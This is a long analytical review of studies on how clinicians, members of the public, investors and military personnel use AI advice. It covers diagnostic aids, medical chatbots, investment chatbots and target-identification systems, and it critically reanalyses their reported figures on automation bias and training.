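The largest of these comparisons comes from Sweden. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary-care doctors and medical students. Participants had to distinguish an acute infection from fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear, a distinction that affects whether a child gets antibiotics. They assessed all the photographs first without AI, then again in a different order with probabilities from a fake AI. These probabilities favored the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

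| Clinical experience (Hedman) | All photographs, alone | All photographs, with AI | Three wrong-advice photographs, alone | Three wrong-advice photographs, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 64% | 74% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 61% | 73% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 64% | 75% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 69% | 80% | 56% | 36% |

The aid raised accuracy by a similar amount in every group. On the three photographs where the AI's advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than in any other group. This conflicts with Hedman and colleagues' statement that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", which is based on an index that compares errors with and without the AI. The most experienced doctors still did best with wrong advice, but only because they were better at judging eardrums to begin with, and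 their experience did not clearly help them resist the AI.

Participants failed to take good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice. By the published counts, they stayed wrong despite correct advice 746 times and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 174 times. But these counts imply an overall accuracy of 70% with the AI, while the paper reports 75%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

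The three photographs on which the AI gave wrong advice were also harder than the rest, which made its errors more difficult to spot. Everyone saw the photographs without the AI first, so familiarity or fatigue could have affected the second round. Participants knew nothing about how accurate the AI was or how it worked, so the study shows how much clinical experience helps people who haven't been trained to use the aid.

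### Autism referrals

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read four children's records each and decide which children to refer for an autism evaluation. For two of the four records, software underlined behaviors that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. Participants were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

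When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the software was right, trainees did slightly better, at 69% against 56%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise protects clinicians from bad advice but can lead them to dismiss good advice.

These percentages are based on very few decisions. When the advice was wrong, trainees made four decisions, and trained clinicians made six and got four right. If the decisions were independent and training made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time. The researchers found a statistically significant result when they tested whether training changed the effect of correct and incorrect advice, but their test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

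One of the two records with wrong advice contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Even so, both trained clinicians who read that record without the software got it wrong, while three of the four trainees got it right. With so few decisions, one unusual record could reverse the apparent effect of training. Leroy and colleagues recommend training in AI literacy, but their experiment did not include any.

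### Who gains most from the aid?

Inexperienced doctors can be misled by wrong AI advice more often than experienced ones and still gain more overall, because most of a good aid's advice is right. In a mammogram study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), an AI raised the accuracy of junior residents from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants remained the most accurate group, but their rise from 82.3% to 83.9% was not significant. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, found a similar pattern in several studies, though many had only one reader at a given level of experience.

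The pattern did not appear in a larger sample. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the performance of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, using data from the same project as the main experiment in this section. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from the AI.

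How well clinicians know their own accuracy may be a better predictor of who gains from AI help. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of the radiologists' data cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. Similarly, people in the dot-motion experiment who knew when they were likely to be right made better use of advice. Both findings are correlations, but training with feedback might improve this self-knowledge.

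Large trials also show that clinicians can benefit from AI in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. It also cut scan-reading work by 44%, so the trial tested a new division of labor as well as the AI's advice. The lack of any average gain with CheXpert therefore does not hold for radiologists and AI in general.

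### Can clinical expertise replace aid training?

Experts' main advantage is that they get better evidence from their own reading. This helps when an aid is wrong, as it did for the most experienced eardrum readers, but experts can still misjudge how much weight to give an aid's prediction and how much of it repeats what they already know. Working radiologists made both mistakes with CheXpert, so clinical expertise is not a reliable substitute for training in how to use an aid.

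The radiologists had already received some training on the AI aid, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply needed training. Before starting, they learned how the AI's developers had built it, that it used only the X-ray and how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists. They saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. However, the training gave them no practice in combining the AI's predictions with their own readings and checking the result. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

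Doctors respond differently to an aid after long use, though not necessarily better. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. Patient deaths did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

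Expertise can also weaken if doctors rely on an aid. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterward. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the study does not establish that using AI caused the decline.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier paper by the MIT group, suggests that training or better interfaces could reduce correlation neglect. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher on the radiology project proposed teaching people to combine probabilities, which they called "a hard task", or building AI that accounts for people's failure to do so. Such an AI could give less emphasis to findings that the radiologist has probably already seen. None of the experiments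 described here tested such an AI or gave radiologists practice, with feedback, in combining their own reading with the AI's prediction.

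## Chatbots for health and investment decisions

CheXpert made its prediction directly from the X-ray, so the radiologist could not change it, whereas a chatbot's advice depends on what the user types. The user therefore affects both the quality of the advice and how it is used. Information can be lost when the user writes to the chatbot or when they use its advice.

### Ten medical scenarios

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine being the patient (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions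 they considered relevant.

Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched one on the four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each of which supplied 600 answers. Three groups each used a different large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

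When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

The paper's abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group", and CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes them the same way. This is accurate for level of care, where the groups did not differ reliably. But the control group was significantly better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. On both questions, people did worse than the models alone.

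The level of care matters more to a patient's safety, and most people in every group chose the wrong level, usually one that was not urgent enough. People who used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to distinguish conditions the chatbot failed to suggest from those the user failed to pass on.

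| Model (Bean) | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy dropped by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot had made any useful suggestion. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One user whose scenario involved gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

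Two users with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only one user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache started. The models also made mistakes that users could not have prevented, such as recommending a call to Australia's emergency number.

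Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition reported one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone with a headache needs a way to tell whether the cause is migraine, tension or a hemorrhage, which a list of possible conditions doesn't provide.

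Lists of possible diagnoses may not help doctors much either. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* reports that doctors who received such a list from a language model were only 2.5 points more accurate than doctors without its advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between the models' 95% and their users' results looks larger than it is, because the scoring favored long lists by not penalizing wrong entries. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists four or five has more chances to include a correct one. The question about level of care avoids this problem because it required a single answer, and the gap there was about 13 points.

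Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge and to keep its messages short and simple. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did but well below the 95% that the models reached on their own. How difficult a scenario was for simulated patients did not predict how difficult it was for people, so a developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed the problems that real users had.

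The participants had every necessary fact in writing. If they had typed in the whole scenario, the chatbot would have had nearly the same information as when the researchers tested it alone. A one-sentence instruction to do so might therefore have recovered much of the first loss, but the experiment did not test this. The instruction might help less at home, where patients have no written summary and have to notice for themselves which symptoms matter.

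### Newer models, mostly without users

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions than GPT-4o, which it has retired. Greater medical knowledge alone could not have helped people name many more relevant conditions, because the 2024 models already named one 95% of the time. A newer model could help more by asking about symptoms the person left out and explaining which of its suggestions fits the symptoms best. The models had more room to improve in choosing care than in naming conditions.

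Researchers have tested later models on that choice, but mostly without human users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to a summary in *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

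Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that this test was more like an exam than a conversation, because the model had to choose among four lettered options and could not ask questions. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both exam-style prompts and messages written as a patient might write them, and attributed the failures to the format. However, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that all three models tested sometimes recommended too little care even when answering patients' questions about breathing problems, including GPT-5.5, which gave the best answers.

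None of these tests had a person decide what to tell the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this step needs to be tested separately, since doctors do it for their patients by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. How a patient frames the problem also matters. When messages to ChatGPT Health mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often shifted, mostly toward less urgent care.

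### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Doctors know which symptoms to mention and can judge a list of diagnoses, but they have not always gained much from using a language model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it.

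Researchers in Pakistan found a much larger benefit in a similar trial with doctors who had taken a course on language models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors who worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for the rest. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

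The doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognize the AI's mistakes, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which led the trial. The trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, required participants to have completed at least 10 hours of training and to have practiced writing prompts and evaluating the answers. The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4o only after the training, so the doctors without access had taken the course too. Those doctors could use any other source, such as PubMed or Google without its AI summaries.

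The trial therefore measures the effect of GPT-4o on trained doctors, but cannot show the effect of the training. LUMS nevertheless concludes that access to AI is not enough and training is essential. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests more cautiously that benefits may be stronger when doctors also receive training in AI.

Most of the contrast with the US trial comes from the doctors who had no language model, who scored 74% in the US and 43% in Pakistan. Those who had one scored 76% and 71%. Training in the use of a chatbot should mainly raise the scores of people who have a chatbot, so the pattern fits better with the Pakistani doctors having more to gain than with this view. However, the comparison cannot rule out a benefit from training, because the trials used different models, reported different kinds of average, and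 may have used cases of different difficulty.

Even after the training, doctors scored well below GPT-4o, so they had not learned to get everything they could from it. They did beat it in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Ideally, the doctors would have relied on their own judgment in those cases and on the AI's in the rest.

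Later trials elsewhere also found improvement with a shortfall. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either case.

### Wrong advice for trained doctors

The Lahore group next tested whether trained doctors could catch a language model's mistakes, following a plan set out in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

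*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports these averages across all six cases:

| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct first-choice diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Planted errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

The averages mix cases with good and bad advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnosis in those cases by nearly 30 points, from about 90% to about 62% (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

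This fall is relative to doctors who received good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the bad recommendations made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone. Doctors without GPT-4o in the first trial scored 43%. If the cases were similarly difficult, even recommendations that were wrong half the time left doctors better off overall. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented many errors or made no difference. The trial does show that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

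Doctors with error-free recommendations also scored about as well as GPT-4o had alone, and about 13 points higher than the first trial's GPT-4o users, who had to question the model themselves. Part of the first trial's shortfall may therefore have arisen while doctors were typing their questions, as it did among the British public. However, the two trials tested different doctors and possibly different cases.

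A third trial gave all the doctors the same training but varied what they saw on the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

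The traffic-light display, which the researchers call a nudge, gave doctors a second opinion on the case as well as a reminder to be careful, because its ratings came from three other language models. The benefit shows that trained doctors still lacked useful information about which advice to doubt. It doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have gained more or less from the same display.

### Investors who steer the AI

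Medical users often told the chatbot too little, but in a study of investors, those who told it more got worse results. Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman obtained records from a US investment adviser whose customers build portfolios by chatting with an AI that runs on ChatGPT models. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarizes their May 2026 paper. The records cover 3,141 conversations from February to June 2024, in which the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios. Customers invested in about 10% of these portfolios.

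The researchers measured each portfolio's performance over the next two quarters by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above a safe investment's divided by its volatility, or how much the return fluctuates. Each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio, and naming a particular stock or fund with a 9.5% lower one. The ratios were lower because the portfolios were riskier, as returns were no lower. For example, a portfolio that earns 6 percentage points more than a safe investment with a volatility of 12% has a ratio of 0.50. If the return stays the same and volatility rises to about 13.3%, the ratio falls by 9.5%.

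Moss and colleagues trace the decline to investors who chased stocks that had recently risen, held too few stocks and pushed for their favorites without good reason. The portfolios investors finally bought also had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they passed over, again because the purchased portfolios were riskier. Investors were more likely to buy when the AI's language was optimistic, even though optimistic language does not indicate a good portfolio.

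Financial sophistication protected investors only partly. Sophisticated investors did no worse when they named a stock or fund, while less sophisticated investors clearly did. But longer conversations were associated with worse performance in both groups, and neither group was good at choosing among the AI's recommendations. Overall, the two groups had similar risk-adjusted results. Since sophisticated investors usually do better, Swedroe suggests that the AI may be narrowing the gap.

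These data are observational because investors chose how many messages to write. Those who write many messages may already want riskier portfolios, and would perhaps have bought them without an AI. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the last portfolio in a long conversation consistently did worse than the first, since this compares portfolios for the same investor. Still, investors who continue after the first portfolio want something different, possibly more risk. An experiment could settle the matter by letting only a random half of investors revise the first recommendation.

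The Sharpe ratio can also make a sensible choice look like a mistake. An investor who already owns a broad index fund may want to add a single stock, which looks risky by itself but adds little risk to their total savings. And two quarters is a short period for judging any portfolio.

The result also doesn't mean that the AI's own choices were good. In Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, several language models recommended poorly diversified portfolios of large companies that had recently done well, mostly picking stocks that were in the news. Moss and colleagues found some of the same faults in investors' requests. Other models, asked different questions, have been too cautious. In a study reported in King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models recommended safer portfolios than professional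 advisers did, at a considerable cost in long-term returns.

Adding the right information to a prompt can also improve financial advice. MIT Sloan reports that language models gave better advice when a prompt stated assumptions about life expectancy, spending, retirement age, and the risks to a person's job and income. Ordinary users tend to ask only where to invest $50. A chatbot needs facts that only the user can supply, such as their savings or the location of their pain. But if a user mentions a hunch about a stock, the AI may build the portfolio around it even if the hunch carries no useful information.

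### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

The groups differed in how well they understood the decision and in how much preparation they had for using the AI.

| Users | Knowledge of the task | Preparation for the tool | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public (Bean) | Mostly no medical training | No course | Worse at naming conditions, no reliable change in level of care |
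| US doctors (Goh) | Medical training | No course | No reliable change |
| Doctors in Pakistan, first trial | Medical training | 20-hour course | Much better |
| Investors (Moss) | Mixed | Ordinary customers | No comparison |

Only the doctors who took a course clearly gained from AI, but training may not be the reason, because they also scored lower without AI than the other group of doctors. Members of the public lacked the medical knowledge of both groups and answered different questions. Knowledge of the task did not guarantee a benefit for the US doctors, and among investors it helped with only one of the ways they influenced the result.

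Sophisticated users may gain more than others from AI output tailored to them. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, describes a study in which people forecast companies' earnings from transcripts of calls with investors. Compared with the raw transcripts, AI summaries tailored to each reader's sophistication improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated readers and 7% for the others. Readers did not have to question or steer the AI, so the sophisticated readers' larger gain reflects how well they used good information.

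In the first trial in Pakistan, access to GPT-4o raised trained doctors' scores by 27.5 points. Measuring how much of this gain depended on the 20 hours of training requires the figure for untrained doctors from the same hospitals working on the same cases.

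## Military target identification by cadets, officers and the public

A chatbot depends on what its user types, but a military decision-support system collects most of its own information from satellites, drones, radars and reports. Like the radiologists with CheXpert, its users must decide whether to accept a conclusion they did not help produce. If they accept a wrong one, they may fire on their own side or on civilians.

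### What Maven shows its users

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the system combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. The Army's previous command-post software displayed fixed positions of friendly and enemy forces. Maven's algorithms detect, track and flag possible targets in real time, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) from DVIDS, the military's news service.

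Systems of this kind can show each user different information. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the examples of an air defender, who sees possible airborne threats and the friendly units that could intercept them, and a supply planner, who sees which units are likely to run out of ammunition and how to resupply them. Users can also build their own dashboards. Once a person approves a target, Maven sends its details and the firing orders to the artillery.

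Official accounts of Maven's success are mostly about speed. Terrill reports that Defense Department officials said they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is about one target every three minutes, but many people worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. None of these figures shows how many targets the system identified correctly or how often a person caught its mistakes. Even so, every US combatant command had Maven licenses by early 2026, and in October the Marine Corps extended access to all its units.

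The US Air Force reported that in its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), AI tools produced plans faster than people did and, in some trials, with fewer errors. The Air Force hopes to use these tools and made the measurements itself. The results describe the quality of the plans and don't show whether the officers who have to approve them can recognize the bad ones.

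Pfaff (2026), who watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting for four years, argues in *Fighting with Data* that staff now spend less time assembling a picture of the situation and more time testing what it means. Some tests are straightforward. If the software labels an object as a tank, a person can check the sensor data. Staff have no comparable way to check a prediction of what the enemy intends, and Pfaff warns that they may treat a probability as a certainty. The experiments below concern the easier kind of judgment, in which every object has a correct label.

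### Nine thousand people identify airplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practiced on five airplanes with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

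They then judged ten more in 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

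Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compared this rate with an index of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With an AI teammate, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as the index increased, then fell to 16% at the top. The researchers attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. By this explanation, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about the right amount.

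The switching rate alone can't establish the last two points, because a person who switches may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer, and only the second is over-reliance. If the recommendations were right about half the time, as random assignment implies, they contained no useful information about the airplane. Anybody who could do better than guessing should have ignored them, but participants couldn't have known this and had often read that the teammate was thoroughly tested. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI completely correctly.

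Another of their analyses comes closer to measuring good decisions. It compares helpful switches, from wrong to right, with harmful ones among people who had done poorly in practice. About 50% of these switches were helpful among those who knew least about AI, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. Knowledge of AI may have helped people judge the advice, but the researchers did not assign anyone to acquire it, and those who had it may just have been better at reexamining an airplane.

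Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public partly by arguing that military personnel would have no particular advantage at this task, but their next study gives reason to doubt that.

### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a very small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey, from 2022, who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

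| Measure (Kahn) | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched when the teammate was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the teammate was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

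The last row gives the main result. It covers the five easier airplanes, which participants could see well enough to find the right answer themselves, and it adjusts for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These are shares of all the easier rounds with an AI teammate, including those in which its advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

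The gap between cadets and the public may be wider than the table suggests. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, because those who were already wrong agree with it. If both groups had been as accurate on these airplanes as they were during practice, wrong advice would have changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers (8.3/77) and 35% of the public's (18.2/52). The actual shares are uncertain because during practice the airplanes were easier to see and participants had unlimited time.

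Overall, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The exact rates are unclear because the paper's text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its tables give 14% and 23%. The ratio is similar in both.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the teammate was. They switched almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response to the description was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate, because the researchers had set the correctness of the advice at random, regardless of the testing described. The result shows that cadets used information about reliability, but showing that they used it well would require an experiment in which that information was true.

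### Did cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than the public did, but found no difference. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with an AI teammate, and conclude that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance.

That conclusion depends on their decision to count a person as following the advice only if the person switched to it. They therefore seem to have counted someone who was right the first time, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, as rejecting correct advice.

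The totals suggest the same problem. If the AI was right in about half of these rounds, a figure of 44.4% of all rounds means that cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. That would require their first answers to have been wrong nearly nine times in ten, but they had been right 77% of the time in practice. Most of these supposed rejections must have been agreements. The study therefore gives little indication of how often either group rejected advice that would have helped.

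### Training, selection or skill

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this training probably explains the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported this explanation as a finding. It also described the aid as a chatbot with its own confidence indicators, but participants saw only a one-line recommendation and a sentence about testing.

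Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They chose to apply and the academy selected them, and both choices may favor people who are more careful or surer of their own judgment. Cadets who answered the email may also have been especially interested in the subject. The groups differed in sex (women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample) and nationality (the public sample came from nine countries). The surveys were three years apart, and many people first used AI tools during that time. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for selection, nationality or survey date.

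Skill at the task is a particularly strong alternative explanation. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a teammate with extensive testing and training, while a person who is right 77% of the time should need a much better teammate before doing so. The public's greater willingness to switch may have been a reasonable response to knowing that they were bad at the task, whereas calling it automation bias assumes that it was a mistake.

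The earlier survey fits this explanation. Among the general public, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% of the time for one still in testing, while people with low scores treated the two much the same. Skilled civilians, and not only people with military education, therefore took account of how well the AI had been tested.

In the West Point analysis, however, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for those scores. But the scores were based on only five airplanes, so they are a rough measure of skill. Skill could also have opposing effects, because skilled people start with more right answers that wrong advice could change but are less likely to change them.

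Two further results make AI training a less convincing explanation. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, but their scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either, although an analysis that looked for a straight-line relationship could have missed a hump like the one in the earlier survey. Cadets were also about as reluctant to change their answers on the advice of a human analyst as on that of an AI. Lessons on the weaknesses of AI should mainly affect how people treat AI advice, whereas confidence in their own ability to identify targets would affect how they treat advice from either source.

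Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military. Researchers could measure the training's effect by testing cadets when they arrive and again after the relevant courses, with some cadets randomly assigned to take those courses later. The later group would show how much cadets improve without the courses, through age, general military life and taking the test twice.

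### Patriot's mistakes in 2003

Real operators face consequences that a survey can't reproduce. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

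The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight certain successes and one probable one. US batteries mistakenly engaged coalition aircraft twice in some 41,000 flights over the same period, a rate of only about one in 20,000. But because real missiles were so rare, the two mistakes made up 18% of the US batteries' 11 engagements.

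The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In such an attack, most warnings would be real. The same warning deserved much less trust when there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. A crew can apply its training on an aid's reliability perfectly and still make mistakes if the mix of friendly and enemy objects has changed.

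### One minute to identify a Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on March 22, 2003, when a Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft carry a system to answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. They had followed their rules of engagement, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry.

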